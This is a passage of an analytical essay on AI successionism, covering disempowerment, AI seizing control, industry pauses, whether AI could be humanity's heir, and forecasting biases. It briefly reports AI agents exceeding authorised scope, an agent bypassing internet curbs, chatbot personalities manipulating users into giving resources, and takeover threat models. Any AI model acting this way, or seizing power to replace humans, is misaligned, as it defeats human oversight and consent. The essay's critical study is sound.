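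A different criticism is that the theory leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. He uses "social singularity" to mean a similar upheaval that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause.

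Jedlička is right that the change is unlikely to be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and stop it, and argued that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. Jedlička's objection is strongest about the near future. Strikes and mutinies work because employers and generals need the people who refuse to cooperate. People are therefore in a good position to resist automation now, but would be in a much weaker one after it had replaced them.

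### Seizing control

AI might also take power directly. The argument is that training can leave an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, that power is useful for almost any goal, and that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat attempts to correct it. Amadori and colleagues use the term "extinction doctrine" for the view that this probably ends in human extinction or permanent subjugation. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes how AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, but exceeding instructions during a task is much easier than holding power against determined opposition.

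A group of people could use AI to seize power instead. In what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, whoever first automates AI research keeps extending their lead until they can disarm every rival with little loss to themselves. Most people would then lose their influence to other humans, not to AI. Sutton's fourth premise would be false in that world, since the most intelligent entity would be working for less intelligent people. The two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

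### Slow adoption and human control

The best-known case against all of this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society while remaining a tool, and they object to treating it as a separate species. Narayanan expects its effects to take decades because many things have to go right before a capable model changes the economy. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk recalled a man, now famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

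In a comment on Anthropic's September 2026 figures for how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan used software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still employ engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better served. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, and people to do the essential work in between that is hard to put into words. If he is right, wages needn't collapse, because people would keep some work that AI can't do. He also welcomes the bottleneck this human work creates, since it gives people enough chances to check what AI is doing.

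In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens replies that AI may be so unlike earlier technologies that governing it is urgent. A slow transition would not rule out displacement, because gradual disempowerment is slow too. Displacement depends on whether the human part of the work remains necessary, and companies have a strong incentive to shrink any part that delays them. Humans can also slow the work down without controlling it, as when a manager approves the output of a hundred agents without understanding it.

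Narayanan accepts that humans could lose control if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he suggests that governments regulate that process in particular. His optimism therefore depends partly on whether somebody can enforce such a rule on everyone who might want to break it.

### Whether anyone can act for humanity

Taxes on AI, limits on automation and a ban on closed-loop research would all make displacement less likely, but only if enough countries and companies adopted them. Sutton's first premise, that humanity has no common will, is a reason to doubt they would.

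The first premise is true as a description. Chin and colleagues count being unable to come together and choose goals as a way of losing control, so by their definition Sutton is close to saying that humanity as a whole never had control. But preventing displacement doesn't require agreement about how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though those governments agree about very little else. Admittedly, manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and no country gained a military advantage by keeping them. The ban on biological weapons is a less comforting precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme.

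Like biological weapons, AI gives an advantage to whoever cheats on an agreement to limit it. But fewer organisations can build the most advanced AI systems, and they depend heavily on enormous data centres and a handful of chip suppliers, so a few governments might be enough to enforce an agreement.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could pause training, at least briefly. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.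 OpenAI also shelved a planned release, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Each company decided only for its own systems, and its competitors carried on, which illustrates Vinge's argument that someone else will get there first. On 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's broader pause, Google announced a new flagship model, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

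*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement reproduced by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The statement asks for the means to slow down later but does not commit the signatories to slowing down.

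Governments also took limited steps. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. President Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. As reported, neither the accord nor the dialogue limits how capable AI may become.

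Whether these steps can lead to real restraint depends on what the companies want. If each would most like to race ahead while the others pause, each will break its promises whenever it can. But trustworthy inspection could be enough if each would prefer that everyone paused and fears only being left behind. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the pace of progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match that promise, according to ANI. A company that lets inspectors in gives up some secrecy, so if both follow through, that will be better evidence of what they want than their speeches. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, and one large company's refusal to slow down can give all the others a reason to speed up again.

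The belief that nobody can stop AI may make it harder to stop. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that humanity "cannot stop at this point" and that he saw no alternative to rule by AI, although it wasn't the outcome he preferred. If most of his colleagues and competitors think the same, none of them has much reason to try to stop it, and the prediction comes true in the same way that Jedlička's bank fails. Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the change is inevitable, because consent means little if refusing would change nothing.

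A pause of a few weeks does not refute Sutton, because he gives no date for his prediction. Restraint would have to last, which is much harder. Suppose the world has a 90 per cent chance of holding AI back in any given decade. The chance of doing so for a century is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and for five centuries about half of one per cent. Any constant risk of failure eventually leads to failure, which is the strongest reason to take the word "inevitable" seriously. But the risk need not stay constant. If better inspection and enforcement halved it every decade from the initial 10 per cent, the chance that restraint never failed would be about 81 per cent.

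## What an AI would have to inherit to count as humanity's successor

A son who takes over his father's farm inherits it. A stranger who drives the father off at gunpoint only takes it, even if he grows more wheat. If restraint fails and AI ends up with the resources and decisions that people now hold, it could resemble either of them. Which one depends on what it carries on from people, and arguments about AI as an heir appeal to four different conditions:

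- **Descent**: people made the AI, or made it out of human work.
- **Continuity of values**: the AI cares about some of the things people care about.
- **A subject**: things can go well or badly for the AI itself.
- **Consent**: people agreed to hand over to it.

An AI could be humanity's heir even if people did not welcome it. The claim that some possible successor would be good also differs from the claim that the one companies are likely to build would be good. Much of the disagreement over successionism comes from confusing these two claims.

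### Descent from human work

In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec cheerfully predicted that humanity had less than a century left. He expected machines to take over their own design and construction, and then to do without the society that had produced them. He thought people should welcome this because the machines would be our descendants, "the children of our minds".

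Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that culture already passes on much of what makes people who they are, and that machines could carry on that culture without the genes. This argument is better than it may sound. People with different habits and opinions will eventually replace everyone alive today, and hardly anyone regards this as a defeat for humanity, because those people are our children.

According to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton told the essay's writer that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, and asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. But parents do without such a button partly because they don't need one. A six-year-old can't overpower them, and by the time he can, he has usually spent years learning to live among people. An AI could become powerful before anyone knew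 how it would behave.

Descent is also easy to satisfy. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* includes a story about an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI has no experiences, makes no art and erases every record of human history because the records contain useful atoms. If humans built it, it would descend from humanity as surely as any machine Moravec had in mind, but calling it an heir would be odd.

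A successor must still inherit something from people, whoever built it. Suppose a civilisation in another galaxy has never heard of us but happens to enjoy music and forbid murder. It resembles us by coincidence, so it would not be our successor if it outlived us. But if its explorers found our libraries, learned our songs and continued our unfinished mathematics, they would be something like adopted heirs.

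Patel gave Sutton a simpler reason not to be reassured by kinship. He said that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who learned the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power.

### Continuity of values

Knowing what people value is different from valuing it. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that a researcher from a large AI company told her at a New York symposium in September 2025 that he could accept human extinction. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs because they were trained on human writing. But a historian of the Inquisition can know exactly what the inquisitors valued without sharing their values. A model trained on human writing likewise learns about both kindness and cruelty, and that knowledge does not determine which it will act on.

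An heir does not have to keep everything. People today reject much of what their medieval ancestors believed but are still their descendants. Sutton told Patel that children always come up with values that seem strange to their parents, and asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he pointed out that parents without a complete theory of morality still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

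Moral change also tends to follow a path that people can trace. Opponents of slavery, for example, appealed to beliefs about God and liberty that many slaveholders claimed to share. An AI would have a fair claim to be continuing our values if its own developed from them through arguments people could examine, but not if its values came from an unnoticed mistake in training, however much it knew about us.

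The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, asks for a closer resemblance to humans. He argues that people's lives gain meaning from a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after their own deaths, and that artificial offspring could supply it. This works only if those lives are enough like ours for us to care how they go.

Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value", according to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. This definition does not require the AI to carry on anything human.

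Faggella's best argument compares humanity to a torch and consciousness to its flame. He told the symposium that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible. Humanity carries the flame for now, but another carrier might take it much further, and he thinks it would be silly to care more about the torch than the flame. He also expects humanity to fade out fairly soon after AI reaches human level, whatever people want, so he thinks the real choice is what comes next.

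The weak point in his definition is the word "subsequently", which makes moral value a consequence of capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. Alexander's paperclip machine would exceed humanity in all three and have no moral value. The torch argument does not have this problem because it treats experience as essential, but then the definition should require it too.

### Whether anyone is there

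Sutton also seems to want conscious successors. In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that the "light of humanity", including "our consciousness, if you will", could go on without "meat humans". If the machines that replaced us felt nothing, no one would be left to experience their achievements. Bostrom called such a society "a Disneyland without children".

An heir doesn't strictly have to be conscious. A university can inherit a house, and an unconscious AI could similarly preserve human languages and institutions. But nothing would be good or bad for that AI, so its success would be poor compensation for the loss of beings who have experiences.

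Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidates for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

Asking AI systems whether they have feelings does not help much, because a language model learns from text full of people describing their feelings and could produce such descriptions whether or not it had any. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that incentives distort the answers in both directions. Chatbot personalities that claim to be conscious can win over protective users who help them spread, while companies often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious. He also considers it unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally. People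 could therefore mistakenly replace themselves with machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that feel a great deal. Even a conscious successor would be no improvement on humanity if its life were mostly miserable.

### Who would have to agree

An AI that seized power could descend from people and share their values without being their rightful heir. Similarly, in English and American law, someone who murders his father generally can't inherit from him, even though he is still his son and may share his tastes.

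Torres (2026) claims in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI or any other digital minds to take over. The exact share is uncertain, but Faggella seems to agree that his side is a small minority. When a former member of Congress told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

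The writer Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that hardly anyone has the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so the personal beliefs of those who do could shape decisions for a whole civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Jacobin that Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to play dice with humanity's future, which he thought should be a crime.

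Replacement doesn't have to involve force. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) suggests that humanity could die out in comfort, with people choosing artificial children or with each generation much smaller than the last. If every generation were half the size of the last, 8.3 billion people would shrink to one person in 33 generations, or roughly 800 years.

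But extinction by free choice requires everyone to make the same choice. If 1 per cent of people had enough children to replace themselves, and their descendants did the same, the population would settle at about 83 million. Anyone who wanted to complete the replacement would have to stop these people from having children, which Shiller does not support. So voluntary replacement would probably leave a small human minority in a world of AIs.

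Agreement won through manipulation wouldn't count as consent either. Kulveit notes that some personalities of ChatGPT 4o had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be better at persuading people.

These imaginary cases meet some of the conditions and fail others:

| Case | Descent | Human values | A subject | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
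| Alexander's paperclip machine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unfeeling caretakers that people elect to preserve human culture | Yes | In behaviour | No | Yes |
| Kind, conscious AIs that seize power to stop a war | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blissful machines that people invite to take over, with no interest in anything human | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A distant civilisation that resembles us by chance | No | Yes | Yes | No |

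The caretakers and the AIs that stop a war would be recognisable heirs, but the paperclip machine and the distant civilisation would not. The blissful machines are the hardest case. People made them and wanted them, but nothing human would continue in them, so they seem closer to a charity that receives a bequest than to a child. If that is right, descent and some continuity of values make something an heir. Its right to what it takes over then depends on consent, and its existence can be good for it only if it is a subject.

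### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller's argument is about how well artificial minds would live, so it doesn't require them to be humanity's heirs. He assumes that people will be able to make minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, and that could therefore fall in love, write novels and feel joy. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out ageing, cruelty and other human failings. Evolution, he points out, shaped people for survival rather than well-being.

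Shiller then asks what people owe to the future. Most would agree that it is wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by leaving later generations a much hotter planet. Yet climate policy affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, so the people living on the hotter planet would not have existed under a policy that prevented the warming. If it is wrong to make future lives much worse for a small gain to ourselves, even when this changes who will live them, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make them much better at a small sacrifice.

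Suppose the same land and energy could support either ten people whose lives each score 6 on a scale of well-being, or twenty artificial beings whose lives each score 9. The totals are 60 and 180. Shiller concludes that the good and decent thing would be for humanity to let the artificial beings have the planet, though he leaves open whether it would be a duty.

He answers the obvious objections. Some people think that struggle and imperfection make life better, but he replies that designers could include as much of both as helps, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount. Medicine might perfect people instead, but they would still need a great deal of food and space. Nor would diversity have to be lost, since artificial beings could vary far more than humans do and a few small human communities could remain.

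The argument is weakest where it assumes that humans would lose little by being replaced. Shiller pictures the last humans living in relative comfort with their artificial progeny for company. But if Danaher is right that people's lives gain meaning from the lives that come after them, then planting an orchard or looking for a cure for cancer would lose some of its point unless people cared about the newcomers as their own. How much people would lose therefore depends on whether they regard the AIs as heirs, so Shiller has to address that question after all.

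Shiller accepts that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could doubt that people will ever be able to create artificial minds, or to know that they have succeeded. They could also hold that something in humanity is irreplaceable, or that people owe the future very little.

### The charge of speciesism

People who resist replacement often face accusations of speciesism, which means giving beings more moral weight simply because they belong to one's own species. Page accused Elon Musk of it in 2015. Musk says the disagreement led him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). Shiller similarly compares attachment to one's species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

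The charge is fair against anyone who would ignore an AI's suffering merely because the AI runs on silicon, but weaker against people who simply want humanity to continue. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended them in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2006 essay published after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be more or less important. People judge value from their own point of view, from which the fact that someone is human is a good reason to help her. Racists, by contrast, seldom offer race alone as a reason, and make up differences in ability or character to support their prejudice.

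Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who study us carefully and conclude that their part of the universe would be better without us. Anyone who thinks only impartial arguments count might have to help them get rid of us. He thought the right question to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?"

Nationalists ask the same question, which ought to make anyone uneasy. But people can want their own kind to survive without thinking that nobody else matters. A mother may save her own child from a fire first, but she has no right to burn down the neighbours' house. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to let AI replace it, but it can't justify tormenting conscious machines.

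The AI researcher Nina Panickssery also defends preferring our own kind, and the statistician Olle Häggström criticised successionism in 2026. Samuel argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". But she agrees with the successionists that people won't look the same in a million years, and she thinks humanists need a better answer to the question of what humanity should become.

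Loyalty is a limited argument, though, because if AIs turn out to be subjects who care about their own kind, they can give the same reason for wanting the planet. Sutton told Patel that humans should avoid feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first". On Williams's view, neither humans nor AIs have a cosmic title to the Earth, so humans can't answer Sutton by claiming one. The two sides would have to negotiate, and people would do better to start while they still have bargaining power.

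### Some successor, and the likely one

Several of Kulveit's objections don't depend on loyalty. He accepts that some future version of humanity may want to hand over to a successor, but he objects that successionists defend this modest claim and then act as if they had shown that whatever successor arrives by default would be good. Shiller's artificial beings would come from designers who cared above all about giving them good lives, whereas companies compete to build AI that does work customers will pay for. Even a sound argument for Shiller's beings therefore gives people very little reason to welcome what those companies produce.

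Kulveit also thinks that people are not yet in a position to decide whether to replace humanity. Individuals could become much wiser, and humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. Nobody fully understands consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy something important that people had never noticed. He adds that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. This argument is weaker, because many of those ancestors would be appalled by how their descendants live now, and hardly anyone takes that as a reason to change.

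The case for waiting is strong even for someone who accepts Shiller's sums. Suppose his totals of 180 for artificial beings and 60 for humans in each generation are right, except that the artificial total is zero if the beings aren't conscious. People could replace themselves at once, or they could wait one generation, find out whether the beings are conscious, and then choose the better option.

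| Chance that the AIs are conscious | Expected total per generation if people replace themselves at once | Expected total per generation after waiting for one | Waiting pulls ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 120 | 2 generations |
| 90% | 162 | 168 | 18 generations |
| 99% | 178.2 | 178.8 | 198 generations |

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the AIs are conscious should therefore wait if he expects the future to last more than 18 generations, or about 450 years. Faggella wants a successor that can populate galaxies, which would take far longer than that, so by his own standards he has good reason to wait. This calculation assumes that one generation of research would settle whether the AIs are conscious, and that people would still have the choice afterwards. If a careless competitor could make the decision for them in the meantime, waiting would be worth less unless they could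 also stop the competitor.

### People who become something else

Some people who dislike separate machines taking over would still like humanity to turn into something else. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with machines. The most extreme way to merge would be to copy a brain into a computer. Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have this done when he dies.

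In October 2026, Torres argued that such plans also lead to human extinction, even though posthumans would be transformed versions of people. Torres distinguishes a replacement view, in which posthumans take the place of ordinary people, from a coexistence view, in which the two live side by side. Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and use up resources posthumans wanted.

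Posthumans might keep humanity alive even if they didn't need it. People keep dogs and nature reserves without needing them, and the first posthumans would have ordinary human parents and friends. Torres's evidence about what technology leaders want is also mixed. Dario Amodei wrote that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations, which Torres counts as a posthuman ambition. But Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out, and plenty of people who hope to transcend those limitations would be horrified by human extinction.

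Whether becoming posthuman counts as succession depends on how it happens. If a woman gradually and willingly replaced parts of her brain with devices, and kept her friends, her projects and her sense of humour, nobody would have succeeded her, just as an adult does not succeed the child she once was. If everyone changed this way, humanity would have altered itself without acquiring a successor.

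Copying is different. Suppose a company scans the woman's brain without harming it, runs the copy, and then tells her that the world no longer needs her. She would have good reason to object, because the copy's survival would not save her from dying. The copy is more like a child who remembers its mother's whole life. If such copies replaced humanity, they would therefore be its successors, though with a much better claim to inheritance than Moravec's robots.

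### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts. Its only job is to load the operating system and hand over control. Musk used this metaphor for humanity before Altman did. In an August 2014 tweet, quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader". In early October 2026 he sounded happier about the idea, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

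Many readers took this as an endorsement of successionism. According to Torres, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally made his aims clear. A Mother Jones writer, in *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), took Musk to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning but was still concerned about safety.

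Musk does not say in the post what should happen to people, so the harsher readings go beyond what he wrote. People could welcome AI's success without wanting it to replace them, as a parent welcomes a child's. But a bootloader passes on control and nothing of itself, so his image, taken literally, implies that AI would displace humanity without inheriting anything from it. In a later podcast interview, Musk said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). That supports the milder reading, although anyone who runs an AI company has an obvious reason to say so in public.

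## How human self-regard shapes these predictions

Many people besides Musk hold views about succession that suit them. Money explains some of this, but people also want to think well of themselves and their species, which can bias their forecasts in either direction. They may be tempted to deny that a machine could ever replace us, or to believe that one could, because whoever builds humanity's successor will have done something enormously important.

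### Reasons to deny it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed the "Heads in the Sand" objection to thinking machines, which holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He thought people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the question. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation.

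In a 1917 essay, Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed people among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people are not fully in charge of their own minds. Later writers have added intelligent machines as a fourth blow, often implying that anyone who doubts them is repeating the mistake of those who rejected Copernicus. But an idea that hurts people's pride can still be false. Phrenologists claimed that the bumps on people's skulls revealed their characters, and those who took offence were right to reject the theory. People can also flatter themselves by describing how humanity has been humbled. Freud placed his own work beside that of Copernicus and Darwin, and he thought his blow was probably the most wounding of the three.

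People can also protect their pride by changing what counts as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler observed that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996, he said he had once believed chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

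If people did this after every success, no machine could ever count as intelligent. But Hofstadter did learn from Deep Blue that a machine could play superb chess and do almost nothing else. The best way to avoid raising the standard after a success is to write down beforehand what would count as one. Enthusiasts need to do this too, because they can lower the standard. The developers who announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived used a much easier standard than Vinge's.

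### Reasons to believe it

Moravec called future machines "ourselves in more potent form", which makes their makers like parents who can share in a child's achievements without having to match them. Sutton gives the people of this century a grander role. He told Patel that they should be proud of bringing about a great transition in the universe, a view he reached by setting aside the human point of view and taking the universe's. But in his account, one species, and mainly one profession within it, starts one of only four great stages in the history of the cosmos. Few conclusions could flatter an AI researcher more. That doesn't make his view wrong, but it means that taking the universe's point of view has not removed the temptation to feel important.

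Fearing AI can also be flattering. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that belief in AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret insight with very high stakes. People who expect a catastrophe and work to prevent it can also see themselves as heroes.

### Why successionism might spread

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unreliable by pointing to what causes people to hold it. The most detailed one about succession is Kulveit's essay of October 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. It asks why successionist ideas would spread whether or not they are true. In his account, holding beliefs that clash is uncomfortable. When many people share the same discomfort, they try out combinations of existing ideas, and the combinations that relieve it catch on. He lists five sources of discomfort:

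1. Most people who advance AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they want to see themselves as good.
2. Human skills and achievements may come to matter much less, which is sad even if nobody dies.
3. Extinction is dreadful to think about.
4. People want to be on the winning side of history.
5. Centuries of experience have taught people that technology improves life, which conflicts with warnings about AI.

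Ideas that relieve these tensions already exist. If humans are cruel and irrational apes, losing them is less of a tragedy. If AIs are our children, or morally superior to us, the people who build them are doing something noble. If succession is inevitable, nobody is to blame for it and joining in is sensible. Kulveit also finds echoes of the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed, power and the strong replacing the weak. Someone who accepts enough of these ideas can build AI, feel like a hero and expect a good future. He thinks successionism is a less common way to relieve the tension than more familiar beliefs, such as that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

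Kulveit predicts that the discomfort will grow as advanced AI approaches, and that it will be strongest among people socially close to those developing it. The evidence on closeness is mixed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. But 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, so working close to the technology had not made most of them complacent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they can't fully control. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade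 at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Kulveit could answer that resigning and speaking out are both ways to relieve the tension. But if his account fits people who welcome succession or dread it, and who stay or leave, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. A better test would be to survey researchers before they joined an AI company and again some years later, and compare their answers with those of researchers who stayed at universities. Comparing the two groups only once can't show whether the job changed their views, because people who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take it.

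Commenters on the essay objected, more basically, that a belief can relieve tension and still be true. A patient who hears that her tumour is benign is relieved, and the doctor is usually right. One commenter warned that explaining beliefs almost entirely by the comfort they bring would undermine nearly everything anyone believes. The same commenter noted that Kulveit regards successionism as "false and dangerous", so an explanation that ignores the arguments for it suits him. Another compared Kulveit's explanation to the old complaint that an idea spreads because it is convenient for one's enemies. A commenter who did not work in AI argued that if people are likely to destroy themselves anyway, powerful AI might at least ensure that some intelligence survives, a reason for building it that has nothing to do with guilt.

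Kulveit replied that ethics and the distant future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that without philosophical discipline they tend to settle on one that fits what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he described. Shiller, a philosopher who made a careful case for replacement, is at least a partial exception. The difficulty of the subject is a good reason for caution, including among confident opponents of succession. Kulveit's case that successionism is false depends on his separate arguments about consent and what humanity might lose, not on his account of how it spreads.

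### Sutton on entitlement

Sutton tries to debunk the other side by warning Patel against feeling entitled to a good future because humans were here first. This argument counts only against people who appeal to being first. Most people who want humans to stay in control have other reasons, such as not wanting their children to be killed or ruled by something they didn't choose.

The charge of entitlement is circular as a debunking argument. To call someone's attitude "entitlement" in the critical sense, one first has to show that they have no good claim. If a stranger moves into a woman's flat and she objects, he could accuse her of feeling entitled to it, but whether she is entitled depends on the lease rather than her feelings.

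Sutton also argues that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, because other people want different futures and will fight over them. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families, which they can control better than the universe. This is sensible advice, but it counts at least as strongly against building superintelligence, because a company that builds it changes the future of everyone on Earth, including people who would rather be left alone with their families.

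Earlier in the interview he had suggested that people's attitudes to AI depend on how they feel about change. People who like the present are wary of change, but he finds the present "pretty bad" and is open to it. That could explain his own optimism as well as other people's fear. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that someone unhappy under the tsar should still have asked which kind of change they would get.

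None of this affects Sutton's forecast. Succession will happen if his four premises are true, and their truth doesn't depend on how entitled people feel.

### Whether forecasters expect AI in their own lifetimes

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine described a form of wishful thinking that is easy to check. He proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict a marvellous technology will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy it. He named it partly after Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected public predictions that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that each forecaster's date fell around their seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data.

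Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters tend to predict a hoped-for technology will arrive just before they die. They reduced 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to a single year each, and could estimate the forecaster's expected year of death for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of that death. If the gaps were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17 per cent would fall within that ten-year window by chance.

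AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a later check of the law against a corrected version of the data. If the law held, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old would predict it in 10, so age and predicted delay would have a correlation close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts also suggests that Maes might have found something different because copying a mind into a computer could save the forecaster from death, while human-level AI wouldn't obviously do so. The law may therefore still apply to people like Kurzweil, who expect to merge with their machines.

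Armstrong and Sotala did find that predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. That is a convenient distance, because the technology is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong for most of a career. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this result came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they took it to show whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions:

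| Forecasters | Expect AI in 10–25 years | Expect AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

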